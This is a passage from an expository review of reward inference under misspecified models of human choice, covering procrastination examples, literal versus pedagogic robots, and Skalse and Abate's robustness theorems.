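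In general, for any behaviour and any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The anti-rational trick also works for any explanation. If a planner produces the behaviour from R, then a planner that first reverses the sign of its reward function, and then plans in the same way, produces the same behaviour from −R.

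This ambiguity is worse than the ordinary kind, which more observation can resolve. Rawat and Rust report a proof that, if the choice model is known, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. Without a known model, all three explanations still fit the commuter's behaviour in every environment.

A machine can't guarantee low regret by hedging either. Suppose the rewards of train and bus can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the machine books the train with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if the bus is better by 2, and 2(1 − q) if the train is better by 2. Whatever q is, at least one of these is 1 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to sequences of actions: for any plan, some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest possible.

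*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal account of the argument, describes a simple device that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The device may have wanted to press the first button, and the switch overrode its wishes, like forced brain surgery. It may always have wanted to press the second, and the switch freed it from a social obligation. Or the switch may have changed which button it enjoyed pressing. One reader objected that the device has no values, and that the same analysis would give values to a retractable pen. Another suggested that a reward function applies when something really works by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing the action that scores best.

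That second suggestion uses information about how the person made the choice, which could help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. She calls either way, but an observer who could read her reasoning would see whether she was weighing the cards or his manner. The observer would still need to know which processes in her brain represent cards and which represent people.

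### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists' preference for simple theories doesn't rule out absurd explanations such as the anti-rational commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure the absurd explanations are very simple.

Any program that explains a person's behaviour with a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", to reproduce that behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But adding a few lines to that description is enough to produce an absurd explanation. In one, the person has no preferences, and the planner ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour. In another, the person is rational, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and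 0 for everything else, so every mistake counts as something they wanted. Both explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

The correct explanation also has an anti-rational twin that differs by two minus signs. A preference for simplicity gives the two almost equal weight. If only these two explanations remained, their average reward would be close to zero for every option. A machine that maximised the average reward, following Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, would then have almost no reason to prefer any option.

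These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stood for the correct explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. They also conjecture, and argue for but do not prove, that the correct explanation is longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. A correct account of human bias would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. The result about the twin does not depend on this conjecture.

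People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these from observation alone. Even a weak assumption, such as that the commuter does better than chance by their own standards, rules out both the anti-rational explanation and the one with no preferences.

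The discounting model of Alice contains a normative assumption too. It counts her full reward of 2.6 as what she values and treats her preference for ease today as a bias, but she would behave the same way if that preference were a genuine taste for the present. Suppose a machine could give her a treat worth 1 unit today by cancelling the paper. If the undiscounted values are the true ones, it should not cancel the paper, which is worth 1.6 after the cost of writing it. It should cancel if her discounting is a genuine taste, because she currently values the plan to write tomorrow at only 0.37.

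### Trying to learn the bias anyway

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few weak assumptions would be enough to learn a bias from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks.

The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that added or subtracted points. Simulated people moved through them, each with one of five biases or none. Some were naive hyperbolic discounters, some were sophisticated ones, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned. Each of the six types had one version that always took the step that seemed best and another that chose by softmax.

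A neural network served as the planner. The researchers adjusted the network until it matched a person's behaviour, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards until it reproduced that person's behaviour in new grids. When they used known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 grids and inferred the rewards in another 1,000. When they assumed that the person's behaviour was near-optimal, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards, either together or in turn.

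For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained other networks only to imitate an optimal or a softmax planner, without trying to learn the person's bias. They also tried an exact planning calculation designed for an optimal person. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a machine earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the types of person.

| Model of the person | Without random noise | With random noise | All twelve |
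|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assuming an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network imitating an optimal planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network imitating a softmax planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that started near-optimal and then adjusted | 84–87% | 86% | 85–86% |

Shah and colleagues stress that using a network at all reduces the reward obtained. For an unbiased person without noise, the exact calculation led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the two learning methods reached 86.9% and 86.2%. The network trained to imitate an optimal planner reached only 87.3%, even though the person did plan optimally. Most of the loss therefore came from the network's approximate planning, which distorted the inferred rewards.

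The exact calculation also did better for people with a bias, as long as they weren't noisy. It scored 97.5% for overconfident people, against 82.1% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest that wrongly assuming optimality did so little harm because biased people usually still end up at the best square, even if they take a strange route. Once a machine has located that square, it can compute its own route there. This would not work in a task where the route itself mattered.

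But the exact calculation did very badly with some noisy people, scoring 8.7% for an unbiased person who chose by softmax. Averaged over all twelve types, learning the planner from known rewards was clearly better. The experiment shows that an exact but wrong model can beat a flexible one when the error is small, but can fail badly when the error is larger. The results don't include an exact calculation that allowed for softmax noise, which might have done well with both groups.

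The learning methods also depended heavily on the starting assumption. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behaviour and used no known rewards, the machine earned −4% or 3% of the maximum, depending on the version, about as much as if it had learned nothing. Without an assumption that people pursue rewards rather than avoid them, the network could not distinguish good squares from bad ones.

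### Where the missing assumption could come from

The impossibility result applies to an analyst who has only observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity, and most analysts know more than that. Sometimes they know the rewards in a related task. Suppose Alice has a second assignment that also takes a day and 1 unit of effort, and the analyst knows that it is worth 2.6 to her. She leaves this assignment until the last day too. If she is a naive discounter, her k must lie between 0.8 and 1.6. If she has the same k when writing the paper, the paper must be worth between 1.8 and 4.2 to her. This range is wide, but it shows that the paper is worth the effort.

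Economists use known rewards in the same way. A professional tennis player gains by winning the game, so researchers can treat the reward as known and use where servers aim to infer what they believe about their chances. In a study of serial fiction, researchers set the reward for giving up on a story at zero and measured other rewards against it. Rawat and Rust warn that if an assumed reward like this is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly even though its inferred rewards are wrong. Knowing the rewards in one task helps with the next only if the person has the same bias in both. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

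The analyst could also ask Alice whether she wants to write the paper. Her answer would be useful, but answering is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Alice would give the wrong answer. To use it, the analyst has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. That seems far safer than assuming that they always act on what they want, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

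Shared psychology is a third source. Most people recognise procrastination, and a system could start from such common judgements. In the café experiments, the judges readily explained behaviour by temptation when they knew something about the diner, but after three meals they split almost evenly over what the diner preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

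### What if there is no single utility function?

Every method so far assumes that a person has a reward function and that the hard part is finding it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption. People may have values that they can't weigh on a common scale, and may work out a preference only when a choice forces them to.

Suppose someone has to choose between a job near their ageing parents and a more interesting one abroad, and can't say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, a small pay rise at the job near home would make it the better choice, but many people would still be undecided. A single utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give the job near home the same utility as the job abroad both with and without the rise, while also giving it a higher utility with the rise.

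A softmax model of choice would hide this difficulty. If many people in this position chose each job half the time, an analyst using the model would infer that the jobs were equally good, and a machine relying on that inference would pick whichever job had any small advantage. Tan and colleagues point to alternative models that keep several values separate or give each option a range instead of a single number. A machine using one of these could detect that it had no basis for choosing and leave the decision to the person.

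The objection also makes choice models harder to compare, because regret has no definite value without a true reward function. An analyst could still call one plan worse than another if it is worse by every value the person holds, but many pairs of plans would have no ranking.

How much this matters depends on the task. Tan and colleagues accept that reward functions can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Someone choosing between a train and a bus can usually say how many minutes are worth a pound. Alice's paper is a harder case because what she wants on the first morning conflicts with what she wants overall, and she may not have decided which should count. If she decides only when a machine asks her, the question will have helped form the preference it was meant to discover.

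## Treating a person who is teaching as if they were not

People may act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. As Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) note in *Communication in Action*, people showing a child how to tie a shoelace go slowly and exaggerate some of the movements. A choice model is misspecified if it assumes a person is simply doing the task when they are teaching, or vice versa. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these mistakes is safer.

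A literal person acts on the reward function alone, perhaps with the errors that softmax choice allows. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will lead a literal robot to infer the right reward function. A pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

Suppose a robot knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a place they can reach equally fast by either route. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't allowed, both keep to the pavement.

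When the person crosses the grass, both robots learn that they may cross it too. When the person keeps to the pavement, a literal robot that started at even odds still assigns a probability of one in three to the grass being fine. A pedagogic robot assigns zero, because a teacher would have crossed if the grass were fine. The literal robot therefore learns too little if the person is teaching, and the pedagogic robot concludes too much if they are not.

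To see how much these errors matter, suppose the robot then has an errand of its own. Crossing the grass would save 1 unit if the grass is fine to walk on and lose 2 if it isn't. For a small fee, the robot can ask the person first. After seeing the person keep to the pavement, the literal robot will ask when the fee is below a third of a unit, and the pedagogic robot will never ask. The table shows the average gain from the errand if the grass is fine half the time.

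| Person | Robot | Asking costs 0.1 | Asking costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.250 | 0.250 |

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan proved that these four pairs always come in this order, apart from ties. Write H0 and H1 for the literal and pedagogic person, R0 and R1 for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for a payoff that the person and robot share. U can be the reward that the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference. Then

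U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person.
2. H1 improves on H0 for a robot of type R0, because that is what teaching a literal robot means.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so no other robot does better with a literal person.

The proof assumes that the person and robot have the same payoff, that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching helps a literal robot at least as much as literal behaviour does. The third assumption doesn't require the person to teach well, or even rationally, but it could still fail. For example, a driver who brakes hard before every crossing to show a robot that crossings matter might convince a literal robot that they enjoy braking.

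The ranking implies that the literal robot's worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. The literal robot does worst with literal people, and with them the pedagogic robot does no better than the literal one.

That comparison does not show which robot is safer on average, because its two mismatched pairs involve different people. Part of the literal robot's advantage comes from having a teacher. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the pedagogic robot does better on average only when more than 78% of people teach, but at a penalty of 0.3 the threshold falls to 14%. A designer who cares about the average needs to know how common teaching is and how large the penalty for asking is.

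### Real people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on human data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus doing*. Sixty people recruited online steered a marker through a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points a tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point.

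One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would watch their demonstration and then apply what it taught in a different grid, and that the learner's points would add to the demonstrator's bonus. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped back over safe tiles to emphasise them.

Both robots started by giving the eight reward functions equal probability. The literal robot assumed softmax choice. The pedagogic robot used a model from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, in which the person also chooses by softmax but earns a bonus for teaching at each step:

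reward for a step = ordinary reward + κ × (rise in a literal robot's probability for the true reward function)

The number κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Ho and colleagues chose the model's settings so that its simulated demonstrations resembled the participants'.

Milli and Dragan scored each robot by how often the reward function it considered most probable was the true one. The pedagogic robot did worst with the literal group, and significantly worse than the literal robot did with the teachers. So far this matches the ranking. But the literal robot also came out slightly ahead with the teachers, the very people the pedagogic model was meant to describe. The order from best to worst was:

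1. literal robot, teachers
2. pedagogic robot, teachers
3. literal robot, literal group
4. pedagogic robot, literal group

The teaching model brought no measurable benefit, even though it was fitted to these same demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show that it is worse for teachers, because the difference between the top two was not statistically significant.

### Why the teaching model did not help

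The pedagogic robot beat the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from it. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them were literal part of the time. When they fitted both models to each person, the literal model fit 30% of the teaching group better. They then simulated a group in which only 70% taught, and the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

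People might also mix the two styles within a demonstration. In a second simulation, each step followed the pedagogic model with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 best fitted the teaching group as a whole, and the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time with people simulated at that value. But the best-fitting α varied a lot from person to person. When the simulation used each person's own value, the pedagogic robot's accuracy again fell to 90%, and the literal robot's was again unaffected.

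This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. They regard these departures as the better reason to prefer the literal robot.

Giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model of the teachers did not make its inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan tried this with the mixed model, which had predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model did.

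### Better predictions, worse inferences

One model can predict what people do more accurately than another and still be a worse guide to what they value. Suppose half of all commuters value quiet and take the train on 80% of mornings, while the other half value low cost and take the bus on 80%. Both groups sit by the window 90% of the time. One analyst's model predicts seating correctly but gets the link between values and transport slightly backwards, predicting that commuters who value quiet take the train 45% of the time and those who value low cost take it 55% of the time. Another analyst's model gets that link right but predicts that commuters sit by the window only half the time.

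| Model | Average log-likelihood per journey | Probability of "quiet" after one train journey |
|---|---|---|
| Right about seats, wrong about values | −1.08 | 45% |
| Wrong about seats, right about values | −1.19 | 80% |

The first model predicts better, and would win any contest on held-out journeys, but each train journey moves it further from the truth. Predictive scores give credit for every detail of behaviour, including details that have nothing to do with values. (The theory that someone enjoys 99 days of boring work exploits the same weakness.)

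Milli and Dragan prove this point with a different example, in which the worse predictor infers better because its error happens to offset a mistaken prior. Their printed calculation has an exponent of 3 that should be 2, an error that would reverse the result. With the correct exponent, the claim holds, because the worse predictor gives the nine true answers a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the better one.

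A designer could instead choose the model that gives the true reward functions the highest probability. This is harder to compute because each step of the fitting sums over all the candidate reward functions. It also requires people whose true rewards the designer knows, as in the experiments that calibrated β.

### What the literal robot gives up

Because the literal robot is more cautious, it needs more demonstrations. A pedagogic robot rules out the grass after one walk along the pavement, but after three walks the literal robot still gives a one in nine chance that the grass is fine. Underestimating β similarly wastes evidence but leads to fewer confident mistakes.

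A correct teaching model can therefore help a lot when demonstrations are scarce. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) tested artificial teachers and learners with 100 demonstrations per goal. The score multiplied the learner's accuracy in identifying the goal by its accuracy in reaching it. Ordinary demonstrators paired with literal learners scored 0.15, while teachers paired with learners that expected teaching scored 0.62. But the designers built the teachers and learners to match, so the experiment measures the benefit of a correct teaching model, not the harm from a wrong one.

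Some evidence also suggests that human observers benefit from knowing they are being taught. Ho and colleagues showed new participants 464 of the original grid demonstrations and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator came from the teaching group. They were about 1.14 times as high when observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to teach them, an effect that only just reached statistical significance.

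According to the ranking, that second instruction should have hurt observers whose demonstrator was not teaching, but the fuller analysis in *Communication in Action* found no clear difference between the two kinds of demonstration (p = 0.52). Perhaps the instruction just made people watch more closely. Human observers may also have a better model of teaching than the pedagogic robot does.

Another option is for the robot to infer whether someone is teaching. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, object to robots that assign everyone a single fixed strategy. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that started out unsure whether people were teaching, and it rated the teaching group's demonstrations as more deliberately informative than the others. The failed repair is a reason for caution, since allowing for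 both kinds of behaviour did not improve the pedagogic robot's accuracy.

Milli and Dragan instead suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach. A simple robot might be easier to teach if people can predict what it will conclude.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect rationality

The argument for the simpler assumption does not apply to biases. *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compares simulated people who have various biases with perfectly rational ones, and finds that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the analyst knows about it.

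Suppose an analyst knows that a commuter prefers the train to the bus, but not whether by 1, 2 or 3 units. A maximiser takes the train every morning in all three cases, so the analyst can't tell the cases apart, however many journeys they observe. A commuter who chooses by softmax with β = 1 takes it on 73%, 88% or 95% of mornings, so the analyst can infer the strength of the preference from a long enough record. A machine would need to know that strength to decide whether the train is worth a higher fare. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove more generally that in some environments, softmax behaviour identifies the reward function completely, while perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about it.

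They then tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions. When the learner had the correct model and enough data, every kind except one based on prospect theory, set to its most favourable strength, led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. At other strengths, many of them made inference harder.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A car has to merge between two others, and the driver may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way however much they care about speed. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but otherwise swerves off the road to overtake. The table shows how much an analyst can learn about which of four reward functions the driver has, if the analyst knows how far ahead the driver plans.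 The last column shows the normalised return from optimising a reward function that a second method recovered by maximum likelihood.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.86 |

The most short-sighted driver revealed the most about the reward, but the best return came from the driver who planned five steps ahead. *Human irrationality* suggests training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, which would make the bias a way of teaching.

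All of this depends on the analyst knowing about the bias. When the analyst assumed softmax choice for people with other biases, the results could be worse than if the analyst had ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to consider. An analyst who assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one, or better.

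A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right bias at the wrong strength usually beat assuming softmax choice. So did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, when the two forms were looking only a few steps ahead and discounting later rewards too steeply. These comparisons measured the probability that the analyst gave to the true reward function. That measure penalises confident mistakes severely, so the results don't show how much regret each model would have caused.

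These findings are compatible with the ranking of literal and pedagogic robots. The proof of that ranking relies on the fact that a teacher departs from literal behaviour in ways that help a literal robot. People don't procrastinate to make themselves understood, so a bias such as procrastination isn't guaranteed to help the robot.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, defends the literal assumption for teachers but abandons it for people who face temptation. Suppose two diners order cake from a menu of cake and salad. One likes cake best. The other would rather eat salad and would have picked a restaurant that serves no cake, but gives in at the table. An analyst who treats both as literal will conclude that both prefer cake. Milli proves that the analyst cannot infer what people wanted beforehand from their choices at the table, but can infer it by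 asking them in advance to compare whole menus, provided they foresee the temptation.

In a later talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan argued that better models of people will probably lead to better inferred rewards. This argument rests on a mathematical condition that people probably do not quite meet. Dragan also admitted having made little progress in building better models of people, but hoped that large AI models might help because they have learned a great deal about human behaviour.

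## Theorems on how wrong a model of choice may be

Skalse and Abate prove that some kinds of error in a choice model, even when tiny, can ruin the inference of a reward function. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. Most of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the two groups measure the model's error differently and allow different reward functions.

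Skalse and Abate consider an analyst with unlimited data, who knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. As before, g is the person's real rule, f is the rule the analyst assumes, R* is the true reward function, and the analyst infers some R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to the error if every such R is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is:

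f(R) = g(R*) implies R ≡ R*

R and R* can be "equivalent" in the weaker sense that they have the same best plans of action, or in the stronger sense that they rank all plans in the same order, including plans that involve chance. The definition also requires that f works when it is correct, and that the person never does anything that is impossible under f.

### What each model tolerates

The maximiser model tolerates no error. It predicts the set of best actions in each situation, so it makes the same prediction for any two reward functions with the same best plans. Suppose a person with reward function R* follows the real rule g, and the analyst uses the maximiser model f to infer an R with f(R) = g(R*). If R has the same best plans as R*, then f(R) = f(R*), so g(R*) = f(R*). If this holds for every reward function, g and f are the same rule and the model had no error. Under the stronger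 standard, the maximiser model usually fails even when it is correct, because a person's best actions don't show how they rank the other actions.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a model counts as failing if it goes wrong for even one conceivable reward function. In the grid experiments by Shah and colleagues, for example, assuming perfect planning did little harm when biased people made no random mistakes.

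Softmax inference tolerates much more. It gets the best plans right exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best actions most often. If s is a situation, a an action and Q*(s, a) the action's long-run value, the condition is

the actions with the highest P(a | s) = the actions with the highest Q*(s, a)

This must hold for every reward function the person might have. The full ranking of plans stays correct under only one kind of error, a wrong β.

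The four flats show the difference. An analyst with unlimited data assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and observes three tenants with the same tastes. The first chooses by softmax with β = 0.5, the second is a maximiser, and the third is the satisficer with an aspiration level of 5, who views the flats in random order. The maximiser and the satisficer each slip 4% of the time, picking one of the four flats at random. Softmax choice reveals only differences in utility, so the table sets C to its true value of 9.

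| Flat | True utility | Inferred from softmax chooser, β = 0.5 | Inferred from maximiser with slips | Inferred from satisficer with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| C | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| D | 8 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 |

For the softmax chooser, the wrong β halves every difference but changes no decision. For the maximiser with slips, the analyst correctly finds that C is best but learns nothing about the other three options. If C becomes unavailable, a machine that picks among them at random has an average regret of 2.33.

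Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to an error exactly when the error amounts to replacing the person's reward function with an equivalent one. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, which leaves an equivalent reward function.

An inferred utility function can put the options in the right order and still rank gambles over them wrongly. Suppose a tenant chooses among flats A, B and C, worth 3, 6 and 9, with probability proportional to utility. Softmax inference with β = 1 then returns the logarithms of the utilities, which are in the right order but wrongly spaced. Offered either B for certain or a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A, the tenant should take the gamble, which is worth 6.6 against 6 for B. The inferred values are 1.76 for the gamble and 1.79 for B, so a machine using them would take B.

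A third standard model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people value variety in their own actions, and a number α sets how much they value it. A wrong α is the only error that is sure to leave the inferred ranking of plans correct. An analyst who mistakes this kind of choice for softmax choice can infer the reverse of a person's preference. Suppose one corridor leads to a single room worth 1 and another leads to ten rooms worth nothing. With α = 1, a person who follows the entropy model takes the second corridor 79% of the time, because it leaves more to choose from later. An analyst who assumes softmax choice would wrongly conclude that the second corridor is better.

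### Why the satisficer fails the test

The satisficer chooses B, C and D 33% of the time each and A 1% of the time. Its most frequent choices are therefore B, C and D, but only C is the best flat, so the condition fails. A machine that picks at random among these three can have a regret of up to 3.

With a finite record, one of the three flats will probably lead by chance, and the analyst will take it for the best. B, C and D are equally likely to be that flat. Collecting more data narrows the apparent differences without making C any more likely to lead. If the letting agent tends to show B first, B will lead however long the record is.

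Softmax inference finds the best of these flats only if the tenant is picky enough. At an aspiration level of 8.5, only C is acceptable, so the tenant takes it 97% of the time. A level above 9 also works if a tenant who finds nothing acceptable views every flat and takes the best, as in Caplin and Dean's version of satisficing.

Replacing softmax with another model would not solve the problem. The satisficer with a level of 5 would behave the same way if B were worth 9 and C were worth 6. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person's behaviour is the same under two reward functions with different best plans, no model is robust to that person's way of choosing. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Skalse concludes that misspecification never adds information, so a wrong model can't recover a preference that the correct model could not determine.

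### A wrong discount rate or wrong odds

Softmax choice, the maximiser model and the entropy model all assume that people discount future rewards by a constant factor for each period of delay. They also assume that the analyst knows this factor, and the odds of each action's outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst is wrong about either, none of the three models can guarantee even the right best plans. (The result about discounting requires only that actions affect what happens next.)

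Suppose someone repeatedly decides whether to take a course that brings a reward a this year and b next year, while skipping it brings nothing. They choose by softmax with β = 1, and next year's rewards count for 0.9 of this year's. They take the course 73% of the time, which implies that

a + 0.9b = 1

The choices determine only this total. Both a mildly pleasant course (a = 1, b = 0) and a gruelling one (a = −89, b = 100) fit them.

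An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.91 will look for rewards that satisfy a + 0.91b = 1, such as a = −181 and b = 200. If a machine then plans with these rewards and the correct factor of 0.9, it will value the course at −181 + 180 = −1 and skip it, with a regret of 1. The error grows with b, so a misjudgement of 0.01 can do any amount of damage if the size of the rewards is unlimited.

A machine that planned with the same wrong factor would value the course at 1 and correctly take it. The two errors cancel as long as nothing changes, but then the machine is only copying what the person does most often. They stop cancelling if the timing of the rewards changes, or if the person's impatience is a bias that the machine should correct.

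Limits on the rewards also help. If the analyst knows that b lies between −10 and 10, the machine's value for the course will be off by at most 0.1, although an error that size could still reverse a preference weaker than 0.1.

Alice's procrastination involves a similar trade-off, because her record is consistent with either valuing the paper less and discounting mildly or valuing it more and discounting steeply. But her discounting is hyperbolic, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether their result extends to that case.

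Assuming the wrong odds causes trouble in the same way. Suppose a driver takes a shortcut that is clear half the time and blocked otherwise, and their choices show that it is worth 1 unit more than the main road on average. An analyst who thinks it is clear 60% of the time might infer a reward of 15 when it is clear and −20 when it is blocked, since 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 1. Under the correct odds, these rewards make the shortcut worth −2.5, so a machine using them with those odds would avoid it.

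Skalse and Abate give an example in which the ranking reverses completely. In a grid where every move may slip diagonally, two reward functions both favour moving right, and no behaviour could distinguish them. If the moves stop slipping, one function favours moving right and the other favours moving left.

### Replacing "equivalent" with a distance

The 2023 theorems count a reward function as wrong even if it is nearly right, so they don't show whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the rewards. In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate replace equivalence with the STARC distance, which ignores differences in scale and differences that change no decision, such as an extra 10 units on every option. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all plans alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Multiplied by a constant that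 depends on the environment, it gives an upper limit on regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst plans.

For the flats, the distance between the true and inferred utilities is 0 for the softmax chooser, 0.24 for the satisficer and 0.43 for the maximiser with slips. Of the last two, only the maximiser's choices identify the best flat, but the satisficer's distance is smaller because the measure takes account of every comparison between plans, and the satisficer's choices at least show that A is worse than B and D. If C becomes unavailable, relying on the satisficer's choices leads to an average regret of 1, compared with 2.33 for the maximiser's.

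Softmax inference keeps the distance below a small limit ε exactly when the person's rule is equivalent to softmax choice with a slightly altered reward function. Once the parts that don't affect any decision are removed, the alteration may be at most about 2ε times the size of the reward function, so a limit of 0.1 allows a change of about 20%. The follow-up gave half this amount, which Skalse and Abate corrected in a longer paper later that year. Assuming the wrong β keeps the distance at 0.

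Skalse and Abate prove that other errors, even tiny ones, can produce a large distance in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus by 0.001 units. With β = 1, softmax choice predicts that they take the train on 50.025% of mornings. If they actually take it on 49.975%, the analyst concludes that they prefer the bus by 0.001. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the model has produced a distance of 1, the maximum.

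However, the commuter loses only 0.001 units per journey. The distance reaches its maximum because it rescales every reward function to the same size, so reversing a slight preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. For many purposes, the loss in units matters more.

Skalse and Abate prove that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size does not exclude such weak preferences. Rewards of 10.001 for the train and 10 for the bus are large, but the preference is as weak as before. Knowing that the preference itself was not weak would help. If the commuter prefers the train by at least 1 unit, softmax choice predicts the train on at least 73% of mornings, so the prediction would have to be wrong by more than 23 percentage points to reverse the inferred preference.

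Any error in the discount rate or the odds, however small, can also put the inferred reward function 0.5 or more from the true one, at least halfway across the scale. This happens because nearly opposite reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and whichever function the analyst infers is at least that far from one of them. Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should use reward inference cautiously, check the inferred rewards carefully and combine them with other evidence. They add that excluding the problematic pairs of reward functions in advance might avoid the difficulty, provided the true reward function is not among those excluded.

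### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong and colleagues assume that a few numbers, θ, determine the reward function. In a simple case, θ might be the value of reaching a goal when the rest of the reward is known. The analyst estimates θ by maximum likelihood. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the estimated and true θ, and the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

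The first theorem shows that a slightly wrong model of choice can cause a large error in θ when actions vary continuously, as in how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is also the one this person was most likely to take.

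In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They like low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The person follows the softmax model, except that if their θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. An analyst who sees such a person pick 1 will infer that θ is near 1, when it is near 0.

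The model can still be almost correct if the interval is extremely narrow. If it is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number in it less than once in a thousand times, and the KL divergence is about 0.006. Although 1 is the most likely single number, a record containing only that number is very unlikely. Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is contrived and unlikely to matter in practice.

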